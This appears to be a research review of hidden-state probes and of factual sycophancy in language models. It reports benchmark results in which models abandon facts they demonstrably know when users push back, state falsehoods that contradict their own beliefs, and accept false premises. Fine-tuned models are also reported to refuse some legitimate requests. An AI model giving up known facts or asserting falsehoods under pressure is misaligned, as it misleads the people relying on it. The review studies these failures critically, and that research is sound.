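Luck could explain some of these cases but is unlikely to explain them all. They make up 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. A random ranking would put the correct answer first that often only if there were about five different wrong answers, and a thousand attempts at a hard question normally produce more. A difference in style might also have helped the probe, because the added correct answers came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model. But its training would not obviously have taught it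 to favour the database's style, since the right and wrong answers used in training all came from the model.

Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy averaged 21.2% with greedy decoding, 22.3% when selecting the most probable sampled answer, and 23.7% when selecting with the probe. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have raised accuracy with the probe to 32.0%. The samples included a correct answer for about 44% of the questions, so the probe also missed many correct answers, some of which the model had probably reached by guessing.

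### Has the study tried every external method?

The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but an experiment can test only a few. A better prompt might narrow the gap. The probe was also trained on labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external methods had no such training. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the model's output probabilities, which the definition would count as external.

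The measured $K$ is a minimum both for what the hidden states contain and for what the outputs show, so a better probe could widen the gap between them and a better prompt could narrow it. The models were also small, each question had only one wording, and none of the external methods let the model reason before judging an answer.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the basic finding for a different kind of fact, economic statistics. A linear model trained on hidden states often estimated these statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, particularly the less common ones. It needed only a few dozen labelled examples, and sometimes none for the statistic in question, because training on other statistics carried over. The pattern held for models with 1 to 70 billion weights, including a reasoning model. An accurate estimate doesn't prove that the language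 model stored the figure, though. The linear model might infer a region's income from other things the language model associates with that region, such as local industries.

### Near misses among the top tokens

Some claims about hidden knowledge rest on the tokens that a model ranked highly but did not choose, so they need no probe. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, report that Llama-3-8B ranked the correct answer first for 17.2% of questions from the database DBpedia, and in the top five for 57.9%. If a model is asked for the capital of Washington state and prints "Seattle" but ranks "Olympia" second, they count it as having kept the right answer.

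Tao and colleagues use a very loose rule for a match. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Port" from "Portsmouth" would match "Portland", and "New" from "New Orleans" would match "New York". They do not report how often tokens would match by chance. If an unrelated but plausible token had a one in ten chance of matching, at least one of five such tokens would match 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$), assuming independent matches. One could measure the real rate by scoring each list of tokens against the answer to a different question of the same kind.

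The paper's headline figure of 57.9% is also hard to reconcile with its detailed results. The top-five rates are 48.3% for the most popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least popular, and every average of these is below 57.9%.

Another experiment in the paper gives a better idea of how much usable knowledge the rankings contain. The prompt had allowed the model to answer "unsure", so Tao and colleagues blocked this reply, took the most probable informative token instead and let the model continue from there. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% on the most popular subjects and from 5.1% to 7.6% on the least popular. Llama-3-70B gained more, rising from 11.2% to 23.0% on the most popular subjects. Replying "unsure" had clearly kept the models from giving some correct answers, but the smaller model gained only a few points, compared with the 40 points implied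 by the token rankings. Some of the gain must also come from lucky guesses, since the models were answering more questions.

### A weak test of the output can exaggerate the gap

The choice of output matters just as much for probes. Armstrong and colleagues reported that their direction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 46% to 59% on science questions and from 29% to 80% on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. The 46% and 29% figures come from scoring each option by the probability of its text following the question. This is a weak test because a correct option can score badly if its wording is unusual. Letting the model pick from lettered options might reveal more, so some of the gain may come from a poor test of the output rather than from hidden knowledge.

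The advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had it produce five candidate answers to each trivia question, then used the direction from science questions to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Choosing a correct candidate whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the change of format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the model's own answers varied in length.

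The large gain on TruthfulQA may come partly from a shift towards cautious answers. In a test about myths, a cautious answer such as "nothing in particular happens" is often true, and a direction computed from such questions can favour cautious answers even when the model doesn't know the subject. In the three smallest models, the direction computed from science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself.

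Beating a weak score of this kind is not enough to establish hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* is less open to this objection because it included a prompt that asked the model to judge answers. However, none of its three external methods used a lettered list, which would have let the model compare all the candidates at once. Such a list might have helped Gemma separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group", which it had rated equally likely to be correct.

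Two studies of error detection find that hidden states mostly add little to other information:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used the model's outputs. For a Qwen and a Llama model, AUROC rose by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. It rose by less than 0.005 on a test of whether identifiers existed, where the detector was already close to perfect.
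- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the type of question. At predicting which answers would be correct, the probe was 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these across all questions and 2.5 points worse on obscure ones, with both differences within the noise.

The second study gives a reason to expect this. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must contain that information. The model does not have to represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on facts outside the model.

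Small gains from probing can still be real. Carmichael found that about 40% of the raw probe signal remained after controlling for output confidence, and that methods using only the output could not recover it. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, which is consistent with the large difference between Gemma and Llama in *Inside-Out*. A probe that ranks the correct answer first among many candidates gives better evidence that a model holds a particular fact than a probe that detects errors. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, a probe can flag an answer as wrong because the model is uncertain, even if the model does not hold the right answer.

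### Recalling something is not the same as recalling the truth

Barack Obama's name often appears in training text near that of Chicago, where he lived and worked for years, so a model may wrongly say he was born there. It relies on a strong learned association, just as it would for a correct answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, so they tend to miss such errors.

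One study tested whether a model's wrong answers were driven by associations with the subject. It blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. It classed an error as driven by an association if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama-3-8B produced these errors through much the same internal steps as correct recall. The other errors depended much less on the subject, and their hidden states formed a separate cluster.

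| Method of detecting errors in Llama-3-8B | AUROC, errors driven by an association | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The errors that probes catch well occur mostly when the model has little to recall, and in those cases it is unlikely to hold the right answer. The errors that probes miss are more common for well-known subjects. Errors driven by an association made up 14% of all answers about the most popular group of subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular group.

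Cheang and colleagues defined the two kinds of error by their dependence on the subject, so some of the internal difference follows from the definition. However, separate interventions on the hidden states gave the same pattern. The table also gives some support for probes. The best probe reached 0.69 on the errors driven by an association, where the output probability did no better than guessing, so something in the hidden states distinguishes a few of these errors from correct answers.

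Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where this information comes from in 12 models, using four sets of questions. They blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. In some cases it did, so the prediction depended on how the answer related to the question. In others it stayed the same, and it changed little even when they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

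The probe's verdicts depended on the question more often when the subject was popular or the model tended to answer correctly. For rarer facts, the probe more often relied on the answer alone. That is a problem for claims about hidden knowledge, which mostly concern facts that the model often fails to produce. A probe might score "Volvo Buses" above "BMW engines" only because "Volvo Buses" looks more like a manufacturer's name. Ranking the same candidates without the question would show how much of a probe's success comes from such clues.

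### Does the signal survive a change of wording or subject?

If a hidden state represents the truth of a statement, that representation should survive rewording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed their word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. For each of ten models, they used the probability the model assigned to the altered text to estimate how far that text departed from the training text. The further it departed, the worse the probes generally did at separating true statements from false ones.

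Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a difference in training wording does not fully explain the failure. The signal itself had weakened, and at about the same rate for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Negation did not hurt the retrained probes' performance, which suggests that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found came from applying an old probe to new sentences. Translation hurt performance a lot, although the models assigned the translated text no lower a probability.

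Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. The model may instead have failed to read the altered sentences. A person who knows where Oslo is might still struggle to read a sentence full of typos, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Under either explanation, the result does not favour outputs over probes, because for Llama-3.1-8B the changes hurt performance more when the model was asked whether a statement was true than when probes were used.

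Azizian and colleagues trained probes to recognise correct answers on each of seven sets of questions, and most worked badly on the other sets. The directions the probes had learned were often close to perpendicular, so a high score along one was little help in predicting the score along another. Training on six sets at once still gave poor results on the seventh. Similarly, when Armstrong and colleagues used their direction from science questions on a test of completing everyday sentences, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

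Azizian and colleagues did, however, find that probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions. The probes failed to transfer mainly between factual recall and tasks such as arithmetic or specialist biology. These failures rule out a universal truth detector, at least for these models and probes, but a signal that works across ordinary factual questions is still possible.

Bao and colleagues argue that earlier failures also reflect the models studied. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the bar for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. Probes trained on simple statements also carried over to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models do not always do better, however. In tests by Haller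 and colleagues, one type of probe weakened fastest on the largest Llama model.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model did not encounter in training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this with statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even after the researchers added a method for reporting uncertainty.

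They trace this to three assumptions behind most truth probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no place for "unknown". The second is that the labels in the training data match what the model has learned. A researcher can label "Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, but the model may never have encountered Bissau. The third is that the final token carries the signal, when the signal may be clearest at the word that makes the statement true or false.

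Their own probe considers every token and has separate detectors for statements that are true, false or neither. Across 16 models and three sets of statements, it was more accurate than the common probes and transferred better to new subjects. The directions it found for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites. These results are good evidence against the claim that probes can never find a general signal, though the statements were all simple and covered only cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Invented names may also be easier to detect than real names the model has forgotten.

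### What a probe result licenses

A probe on a model's hidden states can be more accurate than the model's answers without showing that the model secretly knows the truth and says something false, as is commonly assumed. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* illustrates this with a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe that reaches 75%. Out of 100 questions, the probe might correct 15 of the model's errors and get wrong 10 that the model had answered correctly. If the model was almost evenly split on those 25 questions, the probe may simply be slightly better at breaking ties.

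A probe that beats the outputs on new questions shows that the hidden states contain information about which answers are correct, and that the tested outputs did not reveal all of it. This result applies to the kind of question and wording in the test. For the information to count as knowledge of a particular fact, the probe should also rank the right answer above plausible rivals to the same question, and it should stop doing so when the question is removed. It should also beat the best available prompt, including one that lists the candidate answers. *Inside-Out* meets the first condition well and the last only in part.

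Finding information in a hidden state with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states along the directions their probes had found, just before the word that completes a statement, such as "Latvia" after "The city of Riga is in". They then checked whether the probability of the right word changed more than that of a random word. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for their own probe and 0.155 for the simple difference between averages. An older probe scored 0.411, nearly as high as theirs, although it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly. A probe's accuracy in classifying statements is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's output.

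A probe can be useful without passing all these tests, for instance as a warning that an answer needs checking. But a probe alone can't establish that a model knew the right answer when it gave a wrong one or agreed with a user's false claim. The behavioural check is often stronger evidence of that, because a model that has just answered the question correctly has shown that it can use the fact.

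## How often do models give up facts they know when the user is wrong?

Suppose users make false claims about 100 facts, and a model agrees with 50 of the claims. If the model could correctly answer questions about only 40 of the facts beforehand, all 50 agreements might concern the 60 it didn't know, in which case it gave up nothing it knew. But the 50 might also include all 40 facts it knew. The agreement rate is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the model deferred to the user on facts it knew.

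Researchers use a knowledge check, in which they first ask the model about each fact without any pressure and then count only the facts it gets right. A model that later endorses a user's false claim about one of these facts shows factual sycophancy.

In an early study from 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five chatbots often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and were less accurate when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it doesn't give up any knowledge when it changes its guess.

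### One drug under two names

To show that their five models knew the relevant facts, Chen and colleagues relied on their own earlier finding that all five could match brand names to generic names (Tylenol is acetaminophen, for example) almost perfectly. They picked 50 drugs and asked each model to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. They argue that a model that knows the two are the same drug should refuse.

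GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama-3-8B complied with 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, but it still refused only 21.

The 50 drugs ranged from familiar to obscure. To measure familiarity, Chen and colleagues counted how often each generic name appears in four large collections of training text, then took drugs from the top of the ranking and from around ranks 100, 200, 300 and 400. This measure is rough because a text can mention a drug without giving its brand name. The three GPT models complied regardless of how familiar the drug was.

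The models matched brand and generic names almost perfectly, so ignorance of the names is unlikely to explain their compliance. It is less clear that the letter has to be false, because a brand-name tablet can differ from the generic in its inactive ingredients, and a manufacturer can ship a bad batch. A model might therefore take the new side effects as news it cannot check. Some of the compliance may come from misplaced trust in the user rather than a failure to use a known fact.

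Small changes to the prompt made a large difference, which suggests that the models could have used the fact all along. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also reminded the models to recall how the brand and generic names correspond, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and explained that the two drugs were the same. Llama-3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama-3-8B also began to refuse, but 33 of its refusals didn't give the right reason.

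Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, worked even without the hints. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 good refusals written by larger models, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of these gave the right reason. Llama-3-8B's rose from 30 to 99, and 70 gave the right reason. The training also led the models to refuse such requests about other things with two names, such as writers and their pseudonyms.

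The fine-tuned models also refused some valid requests. Out of 20, half of them about real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama-3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals and their scores on ten general tests barely changed. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests still seems a real drawback, although 20 cases are too few to measure the refusal rate well.

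All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so a compliance rate of 100% says little about the models people use now.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on a wider range of facts. It compares the truth $T$, the model's belief $B$ (its answer when nothing pushes it either way), and its statement $S$ under pressure. The model is accurate if $B = T$ and honest if $S = B$. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that always puts it at 15% is inaccurate but honest, while one that answers 11.4% to a plain question and writes 4% in a press release is accurate but dishonest.

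To establish $B$, Ren and colleagues ask the model the same neutral question three times. For facts with a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, so a lucky guess is unlikely to count as knowledge. They also leave out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because a model could reasonably revise its answer. Another language model then identifies which claim, if any, each reply makes. On 150 examples, this automatic procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

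In MASK, published in early 2025, well-known models contradicted their own beliefs on between 26.6% of prompts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so knowing more facts evidently did not make models stick to them.

Ren and colleagues call these contradictions lies. They define a lie as requiring an intent to deceive, which they build into the scenarios rather than measure in the model. Most of the scenarios also differ from a conversation with a mistaken user. About a fifth concern widely known facts that a model would have learned in pretraining. Over a quarter supply the facts in the prompt, so they do not test what the model remembers from pretraining, and others ask the model to continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. The scores therefore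 measure how willing a model is in general to write things that its own answers contradict, which includes agreeing with a mistaken user.

Scores have since risen considerably for some developers. The table shows selected scores from Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished prompts so that developers cannot train on them.

| Model | Prompts without a lie |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 95.3% |
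| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6% |

The score counts evasive replies as honest, along with cases where the model has no stable belief, so a model that knew nothing would score 100%. These two categories make up roughly 25% to 35% of the results. A model with a score of 60% might therefore state its belief on only 30% of the prompts.

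Anthropic's later models have not improved steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4% on MASK, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 89.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model, tells it to assert something it knows is false, it more often complies if it judges the claim to be low in harm, though here it is deferring to the business running the chatbot rather than to a mistaken user.

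Open models also vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model. These scores are normalised, so they cannot be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

### When the mistake is inside the question

People often take a false claim for granted instead of stating it. Someone who asks how old the king of France is assumes that France has a king, and a model that replies "65" accepts that mistake.

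Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with the positions of four German parties on issues in the 2024 European election. They first asked directly, three times each, whether a party held a position and whether it did not, so a model that always said yes would get only three of the six answers right. They then asked loaded questions that assumed the party held the opposite position. For example, the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls within the EU, but one question asked whether voters resented the party's opposition to them.

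| Model | Direct question, correct answer "yes" | Direct question, correct answer "no" | False premise accepted | Unclear reply | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Ignorance explains part of this. Llama-3-8B did little better than a coin toss on the direct questions, so it knew few of the facts to begin with. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in all three attempts on 85% of the loaded questions about facts for which it got at most one of the six direct answers right, as one would expect if it had the same false belief as the user.

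Only cases where the model got all six direct answers right count as factual sycophancy. In these cases, GPT-4o rejected the premise in all three attempts on 53% of the loaded questions. On the rest, it accepted the premise or gave an unclear reply at least once. Mistral-7B did much worse, and its most common result in these cases was to accept the premise all three times.

Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to saving face, the human habit of avoiding open contradiction. The results on direct questions fit this comparison, since GPT-4o and Mistral-7B were much more accurate when the right answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The tendency to avoid contradiction may also vary with the topic. GPT-4o rejected false premises about the AfD unusually often, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the party's position. It may therefore have rejected some of them because the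 party is controversial rather than because they contradicted what it had learned.

A more blatant mistake is easier to reject. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, the same team, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), wrote questions that falsely assumed a politician had given a speech, or even a magic show, at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these premises, compared with 38% of those about party positions. It could do so without a stored fact about the event by reasoning, as it did in one reply, that politicians rarely speak at a rival's conference. Mistral-7B rejected 2% and accepted 92%. The models were not asked about the facts directly, so we can't tell how much of Mistral-7B's acceptance was due to ignorance.

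Newer models still accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's own test, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80.0% of the false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56.7%.

### Warmer models agree more

If models avoid contradiction the way people do, making them friendlier might make them less likely to correct users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on replies from real chatbot conversations that had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

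Even when the user expressed no opinion, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". The false belief therefore accounts for only about four of the 11 points, and a general loss of accuracy accounts for the rest. When the user mentioned feeling sad but stated no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

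Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether a model knew the answer to each question, but the warm models scored about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge exam and on mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the exam. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. Shorter replies do not explain them either, since adjusting for length reduced the average difference only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

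The most useful control was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone does not make models less accurate. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, but a friendly system prompt without training had a similar effect to warm training, though it was weaker and less consistent.

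### Four rounds of pressure

Dutta and colleagues test whether models give up facts they know when a user keeps arguing for a mistake, using a procedure they call Knowledge Answer Divergence. They start with facts that pass their check of a question and its paraphrase. They then argue for one particular wrong answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model, then confidently asserting the wrong answer, then insisting on it and finally appealing to an authority. They count the model as giving way only when it explicitly adopts that answer, not when it hedges, declines to answer or makes a different mistake.

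They save the conversation at that point and ask each follow-up question in a separate copy, so that one question cannot affect another. The last two columns of the table cover only the facts the model gave up.

| Model | Facts that passed the check, out of 1,500 | Gave way | Correct when asked again in the same conversation | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
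| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave in to users who were wrong about equally often. The Llama model rarely returned to the right answer within the same conversation, while the Qwen model did every time. A test that stopped once the model first agreed with the user would have scored the two about the same.

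The models' own confidence ratings did not help identify false answers given under pressure. In one follow-up, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher in 123 of 124 such answers.

### Why so few facts passed the check

Llama 3.2 3B, the best of the small models, passed the test on only 21% of the questions. Dutta and colleagues ran these models compressed to about four bits per weight, and a third of the questions came from PopQA, which mostly covers obscure subjects. Much larger models, accessed through online services, passed the test on 42% to 54% of a separate set of 300 questions.

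Some of the failures were due more to the test than to the models. Two of the researchers checked 690 questions by hand, and only 457 met all their standards, including 95 of the 223 from PopQA. In later rounds, the automatic grader also rejected three correct answers from R1-Distill-Qwen 7B because they were written in full sentences.

The 95.8% figure therefore covers only the facts that Llama 3.2 3B could state reliably. The model should be least likely to give those up, which makes the figure more striking. Faulty questions do not seem to explain it, since the model gave up 93.3% of the facts that passed in a rerun with 300 hand-checked questions.

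### Why other models held firm more often

The larger models gave up a far smaller share of the facts they knew. The rates were 4.0% and 4.5% for two of Google's Gemma 4 models, 8.0% and 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, and 10.4% and 21.6% for Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8, each with 27 billion weights. These models differ from the small ones in size, training, numerical precision and the questions they answered, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

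Within a model family, larger models probably give up facts less often. On 78 questions that all three small Qwen models had passed, the version with 9 billion weights gave up the correct answer 45 percentage points less often than the version with 2 billion. But size cannot explain why Qwen 3.8 gave up the correct answer about 16 points more often than Qwen 3.6 on the questions both had passed. How often a model gives up the correct answer may depend both on how firmly it favors that answer before any pressure and on how strongly it responds to pressure.

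The rates also depend on how the pressure is worded, so a single percentage for how sycophantic a model is means little without that wording. Across twelve other one-message versions written by two of the researchers, the average rate of giving way was lower than with the standard one-message version, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for R1-0528-Qwen3 8B. Qwen 3.5 4B also gave way 27 points more often when the same pressure came over several turns than when it all came in the last message, but the other two models tested showed no reliable difference.

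### Does the fact come back?

In the table, models recover most of the lost facts in a new conversation, but this may partly reflect a change in wording, because the question there also included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a matched control on 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had given up the correct fact. They kept the final question identical and changed only what came before it.

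| What the model saw before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the pressure | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Removing the argument from the context raised the share of correct answers from 35% to 91%. The model could still recall the fact, since its weights stay fixed during a conversation, but it usually did not while the argument was in its context. The model did worse when its context included its own correct answer than when it was given only the question, although that difference could be chance.

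The exact numbers varied between two runs on the same 46 cases, but in both the model did far better with nothing before the final question than with the full conversation. The earlier run gave 42 correct answers against 7. The later run, which restored the original order of the fields in the answer format, among other changes, gave 41 against 16. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the same way as in the later run, the differences between the full and neutral histories were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the Qwen models had little room to improve, because they usually returned to the right answer even with the argument still in the conversation.

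A model that fails to return to the right answer may decline or hedge rather than repeat the wrong one. In an earlier experiment with five small models and 126 cases, the researchers left the full conversation in place but told the models to disregard earlier claims. The models answered correctly 68 times, repeated the false answer 20 times, declined or hedged 36 times, and made another error twice. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then accepted Belgrade under pressure. When asked again, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

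The models accepted true corrections as readily as false ones. In 115 cases where one of three small models had given way, the models replied correctly 108 times after the researchers stated the right answer without evidence. When the researchers instead stated a false answer and supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly only 24 times. They did no better when they had not given way beforehand, with 22 correct replies out of 115. The models seemed to follow the user's latest claim, even when the same message contained evidence against it.

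## What decides whether a known fact survives a false claim?

A model switches from a true answer to a false one when the pressure to do so outweighs its initial preference for the true answer. The flip rate, the share of known facts on which a model switches to the false answer, combines these two influences. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured them separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*.

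Each model answered a question with two lettered options, the true answer and a plausible false one. It then answered the same question with one of 13 additions to the prompt, such as a user's opinion or an expert's. Two checks limited the test to facts the model knew. The model had to prefer the true option under a neutral prompt, and it had to give the true answer at least once in 20 attempts without seeing any options. The second check is lenient, but most facts passed it easily, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20. The facts that passed both checks yielded 147,000 observations.

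### The truth margin and the push

The truth margin is the model's preference for the true answer under the neutral prompt:

$$S_0 = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

De Marez and colleagues average it over both orders of the options, in case the model tends to favor the letter A. If $S_t$ is the same quantity after they add manipulation $t$, the shift is $\Delta S_t = S_t - S_0$, which is negative when the model moves towards the false answer. The model flips if

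$$S_0 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad S_0 + \Delta S_t < 0$$

In other words, the push towards the false answer, $-\Delta S_t$, has to be larger than the margin.

Suppose one model assigns the true answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10%, and another assigns them 60% and 40%. Their margins are about 2.2 and 0.4. If a user's false claim lowers both margins by 1.5, the first model's margin falls to 0.7, and it still assigns the true answer 67%. The second model's margin falls to −1.1, and it now favors the false answer, assigning the true one only 25%. The models were equally sensitive to the claim, so the outcomes differed only because of their starting margins.

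Two models can have the same flip rate for different reasons. Suppose model C has a margin of 1 on half of its facts and 3 on the rest, and a false claim pushes it by 2. Model D has margins of 4 and 8, also split evenly, and the same claim pushes it by 6. Both models flip on half of their facts. Training that added 1.5 to every margin would stop all of C's flips and none of D's, while training that reduced the push by 40% would do the reverse.

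A fact's margin depends on which false answer is compared with the true one. A model may strongly prefer Paris to Rome as the capital of France but have a weaker preference for Paris over Versailles. De Marez and colleagues therefore paired each true answer with up to five false ones.

### Stated certainty and endorsements

The table shows the average flip rate across all 56 models.

| What the prompt adds | Flip rate |
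|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| A user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| A user is fairly sure of it | 34% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| A user is somewhat unsure of it | 24% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| A user is very unsure of it | 17% |
| A role or a reward, with no answer named | under 1% |

The last row covers five control prompts. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. The fifth offered a reward without specifying which answer would earn it. These prompts had almost no effect, so the flips come from naming a false answer rather than from social cues in general.

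A user's certainty made a large difference, and each step up in certainty added more than the one before. The results for endorsements are harder to explain as a response to evidence, because a single random person was more than twice as persuasive as a majority. The phrasing of these prompts may matter as much as the people they mention. Still, the manipulations ranked in a similar order in most models.

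### How size and instruction tuning change the balance

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size, which had also gone through post-training. On the same facts, the flip rate was 23.3% for the base models and 16.3% for the tuned ones.

The tuned models' truth margins were higher than the base models' by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 47,000. This exaggerates the benefit, because tuning also stretches the whole scale. The spread of margins was 3.9 times as large in tuned models as in base models. If all of a model's margins and shifts became four times as large, the same answers would still flip. When De Marez and colleagues measured everything relative to each model's own spread, the tuned models' margin was still higher by 1.10 units, while the difference in sensitivity was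 only 0.15 and could be chance. Tuning therefore made models favor the true answer more strongly, but it did not make them detectably less sensitive to false claims.

The benefit also depended on the type of pressure. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 percentage points for users' beliefs and 6.3 points for endorsements, but only 0.7 points for bribes. With bribes, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had flipped, but flipped 301 that the base models had kept. Most margins rose, but the flip rate depends only on those near zero, which split almost evenly between gains and losses.

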